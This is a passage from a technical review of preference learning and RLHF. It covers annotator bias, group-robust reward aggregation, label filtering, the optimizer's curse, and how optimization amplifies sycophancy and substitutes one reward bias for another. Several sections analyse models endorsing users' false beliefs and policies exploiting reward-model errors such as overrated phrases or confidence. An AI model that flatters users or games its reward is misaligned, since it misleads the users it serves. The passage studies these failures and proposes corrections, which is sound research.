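In simulations, the method's 95% confidence intervals for Borda scores contained the true value 94% to 97% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% without the correction. For Bradley-Terry scores, coverage was 85% to 90%, perhaps because log-odds are harder to estimate than shares.

A developer using the method still has to decide which score to aim for. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the three scores ranked the same 20 chatbots somewhat differently. The method also assumes that, once we account for the prompt, whether people label a comparison is unrelated to what they prefer. Frauen and colleagues warn that debiasing alone can't remove the error that results if users vote mainly when an answer annoys them. Developers also can't apply the method directly to a reward model, because each chatbot's score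 in their data was based on thousands of prompts, while a single answer may have one label.

### Rules that replace the average

Some methods keep the labels unchanged and change how groups' preferences are combined. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxMin-RLHF* that standard training weights each group by its share of the labels. They prove a lower bound on how much a group loses, and the bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share shrinks. In their demonstration, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and the model trained the standard way wrote positive reviews regardless of length. Their alternative infers groups from the annotators' choices, fits a reward for each group, and trains the policy to raise the lowest average reward of any group.

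But comparisons don't determine the level of a group's rewards, so they can't show which group has the lowest reward. New users' reward for B is 0.85 above their reward for A, while experienced users' reward for B is 1.39 below their reward for A. Suppose we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If we give A a score of 0 in both groups, the rule always picks A. If we give B a score of 0 in both groups, it always picks B. If we make each group's two scores average zero, it picks each answer half the time.

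Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average loss with the loss of the worst-predicted group:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_g(\pi).$$

The algorithm needs a group label for every comparison and keeps raising the weight of groups with high losses. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower average performance.

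Losses have a common scale, but they measure how badly the model predicts a group's choices, not how badly the system serves that group. If both groups in the running example must share one gap, the worst loss is lowest at a gap of exactly zero, whatever the groups' sizes. If 70% of one group and 90% of the other preferred B, the worst loss would be lowest at +0.85, the gap of the more divided group. An evenly split group always has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it can dominate training even if its members hardly care about the outcome. Ramesh and colleagues' method reduces such conflicts by adding the group's name to the prompt, so each group can have its own gap.

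Worst-group training also can't remove a bias that the groups share. When Ferrara and colleagues tried a version of it on their signed answers, it removed only 4% to 18% of the shift toward the favored names.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for proportionality, meaning that the policy should give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise votes don't determine those shares, but they do limit them, because an answer's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest share of the vote against any other answer. The method makes each answer's probability proportional to that limit.

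In the earlier example with three answers, X beats each of Y and Z with 60% of the vote, and Y beats Z with 90%. The limits are 60%, 40% and 10%, so the policy gives X 55% of the time, Y 36% and Z 9%. Z's true share of first choices could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It depends on how many of the people who prefer Z to Y like X even better, which the votes don't show.

The team tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its picks beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. But the rule gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first choices, while standard training gave some people's favorites zero probability. The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying, so a group that makes up 20% of the population can't raise its favorite's probability above 60%.

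Like a maximal lottery, this rule gives probabilities for the policy, not a reward. If 45% of users prefer B, the policy would endorse the user's mistake 45% of the time. That may suit questions of taste, but it is hard to defend when one answer is false.

### Annotators under strain

Annotators' judgments may also change with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for the effects of sustained stress, such as from reading about abuse and self-harm. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from strained annotators, and strain raises their chance of choosing a comforting answer by $\delta$, the answer's overall share rises by $f\delta$. If $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting answer, and the reward gap goes from 0 to 0.12. As with any error that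 annotators share, collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, and held-out labels don't reveal it.

Shared conditions also reduce how much information the labels provide. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200 and judgments within a team have a correlation of 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators. This makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

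These figures are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. They make five predictions, one of which is that the more distressing content annotators see, the more they will favor unconditional validation. They also plan a pilot study of whether models offer such validation mainly to distressed users. They acknowledge that the pilot can't show that annotators' stress was the cause, and that showing this would take annotators' records or a controlled experiment.

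The audit's reference point is what the same annotators would choose without the strain. This preference is idealized, so using it requires a reason to trust the calmer judgment. That reason is clear when annotators have to notice a false claim, but less clear when they judge a reply to someone who is grieving, because a distressed annotator may understand better what that person needs.

### When filtering removes error and when it removes dissent

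*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) traces disagreement among annotators to three sources: poor task design or careless work, ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. Developers filter out labels that look careless, but this can easily remove labels from people with a different perspective too.

The safest filters check each label for internal contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops labels whose grades contradict the stated preference, but keeps disagreements about whether the losing answer was "normal" or "bad". For its role-play data, however, it accepts a label only if at least two experts agree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that standard agreement statistics encourage developers to remove annotators who disagree and then mistake the resulting consensus for quality.

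Two reasonable filters can shift the reward in opposite directions. Suppose that on each prompt of this kind, every new user has a 70% chance of picking B and every experienced user has a 20% chance. Suppose also that the developer has enough of these prompts to score each annotator.

| Filter | New users' score | Experienced users' score | Who remains | Reward gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
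| None | | | Everyone | +0.41 |
| Agrees with the majority at least 50% of the time | 70% | 20% | New users | +0.85 |
| Repeats own answer at least 63% of the time | 58% | 68% | Experienced users | −1.39 |

Random errors only shrink gaps, so a filter that removes only those errors should widen the gaps without changing their signs. The consistency filter fails this check, but the agreement filter passes even though it has removed every experienced user. The developer therefore also needs to look at which users a filter removes.

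Ghafouri and colleagues measured the effects of a consistency filter but left open whether it improves reward models. They also found that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar items they had rated, so inconsistency isn't confined to a few bad workers. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. A developer also can't use repeated questions to detect that one annotator reads "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, if each applies their own reading consistently.

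Whether dissent counts as error depends on which of Coyne's roles the annotators have. Filtering out dissent can suit annotators hired to apply company policy, but with a panel hired to represent the public, it would remove some of the views the panel was hired to express.

### Stated aims and actual targets

The gap between what a method is meant to do and what it is fitted to is largest for methods that are meant to remove bias or error but treat the starting model or the remaining annotators as correct. Worst-group methods have a different mismatch, because we can't tell who is worst off from either prediction losses or reward levels fitted to comparisons.

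| Method | Stated aim | Actual reference point | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator effects that average zero | Remove annotators' biases | The average annotator | Yes |
| BA-DPO, default setting | Remove a bias that annotators share | The starting model's rate of the feature | Yes |
| BA-DPO with a target rate | Bring the feature to a stated rate | The rate the developer chose | No |
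| Prediction-powered training | Match the trusted labels | The people who gave the trusted labels | No |
| ABC-Align | Match the trusted labels with less random error | The same people, with some of the cheap labels' bias left in | Slightly, on purpose |
| Debiased ranking scores | Estimate a named score | That score, if missing votes are like the recorded ones | No |
| Lowest group reward | Help the least satisfied group | The group that scores lowest under an arbitrary zero point | Yes |
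| Worst-group loss | Help the most disadvantaged group | The group whose choices are hardest to predict | Yes |
| Population-proportional policy | Match shares of first choices | Upper limits on those shares | Partly |
| Audit of annotators' state | Find distortion caused by strain | The same annotators without the strain | No |
| Filtering by agreement | Remove errors | The pool's majority | Yes, unless annotators only apply a policy |
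| Filtering by consistency | Keep genuine preferences | The annotators with the steadiest answers | Yes, if steadiness goes with particular views |
| Filtering contradictory labels | Remove errors | All the annotators | No |

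## Whether an unbiased reward stays unbiased when a model is optimized against it

Suppose a reward model gives every answer a score that is right on average, relative to the reference point its developer chose. Training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it. Optimization therefore turns random errors into a bias. It can also magnify a systematic error that looked negligible before training.

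### The winner's score is too high

Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every score is unbiased. But the largest of the 16 noise values averages 1.77, so the top score overstates that answer's quality by 1.77 on average. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of answers, to about 2.0 for 30 answers and 3.2 for 1,000.

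This effect is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for business decisions that rank options by estimated value. In their simplest example, with three equally good options, the overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options really differ, because noise then has less influence on which one is chosen. It is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart, according to the 2007 correction to the paper's figures.

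Unbiasedness describes a score before anyone has seen its value. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) point out in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that unbiasedness is no longer guaranteed once we select estimates by their results. Their example is researchers who report only statistically significant effects and so overestimate them.

Reinforcement learning selects less abruptly than picking a single winner, but it also favors answers whose scores are too high. If a policy can write very many equally good answers and their scores have normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the trained policy's average reward overstates its quality by $\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the average reward rises by 2 during training, but the answers get no better.

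A real reward model tends to make similar errors on similar answers, which reduces the curse. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for 16 answers falls from 1.77 to 1.25, because an error that all the answers share doesn't affect which one scores highest.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Start from a prior belief about how much the options vary in quality, then pull each estimate toward the prior average, further if the estimate is noisy. With a prior average of 0, prior variance $\tau^2$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted score is

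$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{score}.$$

Suppose true quality varies among the 16 answers with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise. The top score then averages 2.50, twice the winner's average true quality of 1.25. The formula halves every score, so the winner's adjusted score is right on average.

The shrunken score is no longer unbiased for each answer, because repeated scores of the same answer don't generally average to its true quality. An answer whose true quality is 2 now gets 1 on average, and one whose true quality is −2 gets −1. But the answers that receive a given shrunken score have an average true quality equal to that score. A developer who selects by score needs this kind of accuracy.

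*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the adjustment leaves some of the bias if the prior is too wide. If the developer in the example assumed a standard deviation of 2, the winner's adjusted score would average 2.0, still 0.75 too high. The article also describes an alternative, estimating the winner's value again with independent data. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's value but doesn't improve the choice of winner.

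Shrinking changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. With a prior variance of 1, an answer that scores 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, and an answer that scores 2 with a noise standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.0, so the order reverses. This matters because reward models are probably least reliable on unusual answers, which selection without shrinking would favor. If all the scores are equally noisy, halving them has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model already acts partly like a prior.

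### When the annotators themselves lean toward agreement

More labels weaken the optimizer's curse, but not a preference that most annotators share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what optimization does to such a preference. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other. For a given prompt, training changes the frequency of endorsement by

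$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength (the paper's $\beta$ is its inverse) and both averages on the right run over the starting model's answers. Flattery grows if flattering answers tend to have a high $e^{r/\beta}$. When the penalty is strong, the change is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$, so its direction depends only on whether flattering answers have the higher average reward.

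In the running example, answer B agrees with the user's mistake. The reward model scores B 0.41 higher than answer A, which exactly matches the annotators' 60/40 preference for B. If the starting model writes B 30% of the time and A otherwise, the trained policy writes B 39% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy almost never writes A, even though 40% of annotators prefer it. If the starting model never wrote B, the trained policy would not either, because training only reweights answers the model already produces.

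With a weaker penalty, rare answers with extreme rewards matter more, and they can reverse the direction in which the rate of flattery changes. Suppose the starting model flatters in half its answers and gives corrections in the other half. Every flattering answer has a reward of 1. Nine tenths of the corrections have a reward of 0, and the rest, which are especially well written, have a reward of 5. Corrections average 0.5, so with $\beta = 10$ flattery rises slightly, to 51%. With $\beta = 1$, the well-written corrections become much more common and flattery falls to 15%.

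Developers can also optimize without training by sampling $N$ answers and returning the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this best-of-$N$ selection changes the frequency of flattery by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. With $N = 16$, an answer that outscores 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking almost never appears.

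Shapira and colleagues trace the average reward for flattery back to the annotators' labels. For each pair of a flattering and a correcting answer, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the flattering one, then average over all pairs. They prove that if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, this average equals the flattering answers' average reward minus the correcting answers' average reward. When the difference is positive, a small amount of optimization increases flattery.

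Weak optimization can reduce flattery even when annotators usually prefer to be agreed with. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, wins 1% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of these comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimization reduces it. If no reward function fits the choices exactly, the sign of the average log-odds can fail to predict the direction of the change. The paper gives an example with four answers in which the annotators' average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07.

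### Holding flattery at its starting level

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from increasing flattery and otherwise changes the policy as little as possible. On prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses it:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's flattering answers and $m_0$ the average over its other answers. They prove that, of all policies that flatter no more than the starting model does, this one is closest to the uncorrected policy in KL divergence.

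In the running example the penalty is 0.41, which makes the two answers' rewards equal, so the policy keeps writing B 30% of the time, as the starting model did. The starting model's behavior has become the reference point. People who saw a fact-check favored A by 1.10, so by their standard the corrected reward still scores B much too high relative to A. The right penalty can also depend on how hard the developer optimizes. With the few excellent corrections from before, the same reward model needs a penalty of 0.37 at $\beta = 10$ and none at $\beta = 1$.

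The correction requires detecting agreement and recognizing which prompts contain a false belief, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

They tested whether rewards favor flattery. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an unwarranted "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Three small open reward models scored the replies. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The team then applied best-of-$N$ to a different language model. Flattery rose with $N$ on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

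The problem is common, but these reward models favored correction on most prompts. The measured share of affected prompts is uncertain. The team obtained the two kinds of reply by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive replies may have scored well for their encouraging tone. Deployed systems often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

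### Test answers and the answers a policy learns to write

The covariance formula averages over the starting model's answers, but developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except those containing the phrase "experts agree", which it scores 1 point too high. If 2% of the test answers contain the phrase, the average error is only 0.02, which is easy to miss. If the starting model also uses the phrase in 2% of its answers, and its answers are otherwise equally good, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.25$ uses it in 53% of them. The reward model still gives each answer the same score, but its average error on the trained policy's answers is 0.53.

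Bias therefore depends on the distribution of answers as well as on the reference point. The error in the reward gap between two answers doesn't depend on which other answers exist, but any summary of these errors does, including "this model overrates length by 0.1 per hundred words". Only a reward model with no errors is unbiased for every distribution.

A correction for bias also depends on the answers used to estimate it. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues kept the reward model and starting policy fixed and changed only the average length of the test answers, with length standing for any unwanted feature. This changed the estimated effect of length from +1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting the first estimate lowered the trained policy's true reward by 0.10, and subtracting the second raised it by 0.14.

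### Why test answers can't certify a correction

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction will succeed, even if the tester knows the true reward of every test answer. In an example adapted from their proof, answers have three features, each measured in standard deviations: length, expressed confidence and accuracy. The true reward counts only accuracy, but the reward model gives one point per standard deviation of each feature. The developer removes the length term, and the correction looks perfect on the test answers, where the three features are unrelated.

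The effect of optimization depends on how the features vary together in the starting model's answers. With $\beta = 1$, dropping the length term shortens the policy's answers by one unit in every case below.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
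| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any test score would also be the same. The rows differ only in the covariances in Shapira and colleagues' formula, and the test answers contain no information about those. If short answers from the starting model tend to be confident, for example because they leave out hedges, a policy no longer rewarded for length becomes more confident.

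Lamparth and colleagues define bias substitution as any change in another spurious feature when the true reward doesn't improve. This definition is broader than the name suggests because it includes cases where the other feature also declines.

The theorem assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$ and predict what the trained policy will write. The prediction is unreliable when the sample contains few of the answers that training favors.

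Tests that use only rankings also can't detect changes in the spread of the scores, which affect training the way a change in $\beta$ would. A correction usually changes the spread, so part of its effect on the policy may be unrelated to the feature it removed.

A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing the policies' average true reward and their averages for every other spurious feature. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these quantities. The comparison is demanding in practice because the developer needs a measure of true reward, which requires a reference point, and a list of the features that shouldn't matter. A finding of no problems applies only to the features on that list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence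 and sycophancy, with two or more starting models.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

One experiment tested for substitution in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, against a Skywork reward model, with 0, 4 or 8 points subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens. There were four runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
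| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended, and it looked like a success on length and the multiple-choice test. But the model trained with the strongest penalty got far more trivia questions wrong and was slightly more confident about its answers. Its stated confidence also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it. Training without a penalty left all these figures close to the original model's, so ordinary RLHF wasn't the cause. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

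The fall in accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure to write long answers became pressure to sound confident, since reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. However, confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from the extra mistakes. The researchers did not check whether the reward model relied more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because with four runs the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The results for the weaker penalty could be due to chance.

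Their retest of the length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* also covered Fein and colleagues' probe and the answers that reward models select. Each of the five reward models picked the best of 64 answers with and without each correction, and a judge that adjusts for length compared the picks. With the length curve, the corrected picks won slightly more than half the time for two reward models (50.4% and 51.2%), slightly less for two others (48.2% and 48.7%), and broke even for the fifth. With the probe, they won 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four models but only 46.2% for the fifth. The size of the drop in length correlation on the test answers didn't predict which reward models each correction helped or harmed.

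### What 30 published methods report

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of those the evidence comes from the retests just described. Another 12 found that the trained policy improved, but these works didn't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

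Many of these methods may work despite the missing evidence. The standard is new and strict, and the group applying it is the one that proposed it. One of the five works in which true reward drops is the probe method paper, which Lamparth helped write.

### Testing the policy or the reward

A developer could conclude that only the policy's behavior matters, and that asking whether the reward is unbiased is a distraction. Users never see the reward, and its errors on answers the policy never writes do no harm. Developers can even bias a reward deliberately, for example by penalizing agreement to reduce flattery, which makes the reward depart from the annotators' choices.

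Judging a reward model by the policy trained on it seems right as a test for release. If that policy gives worse answers, the reward model isn't fit for release, even if it appeared unbiased when tested on its own. But testing the reward model takes much less compute than training a policy, and the results partly predict how good the policy will be. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and co-authors, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimized a policy against each. The reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the outcome under best-of-$N$ and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size are high enough to rule out the worst reward models, but not to choose between two similar ones. In another study they cite, the reward model with the highest benchmark score of four produced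 the weakest policy, but the four policies were within 1.2 points of each other.

Testing the policy also requires choosing a reference point, because someone has to judge its answers. A judge who shares the preferences the reward model learned will approve of whatever the training produced. If annotators who prefer answers that agree with them also grade the finished assistant, they may rate it as improved when it has learned to flatter them.

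A developer also can't tell from behavior alone what to repair. Suppose a trained assistant endorses the user's mistake 96% of the time. The reward model may have exaggerated the annotators' mild preference for agreement, in which case the developer should fix the reward model. Or it may have reproduced that preference exactly, with a reward gap of 0.41, and training then amplified it. Fitting the reward model more accurately wouldn't help then, and the developer would need to optimize less or aim for something other than the annotators' choices. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to compare the reward gap with the annotators' votes.
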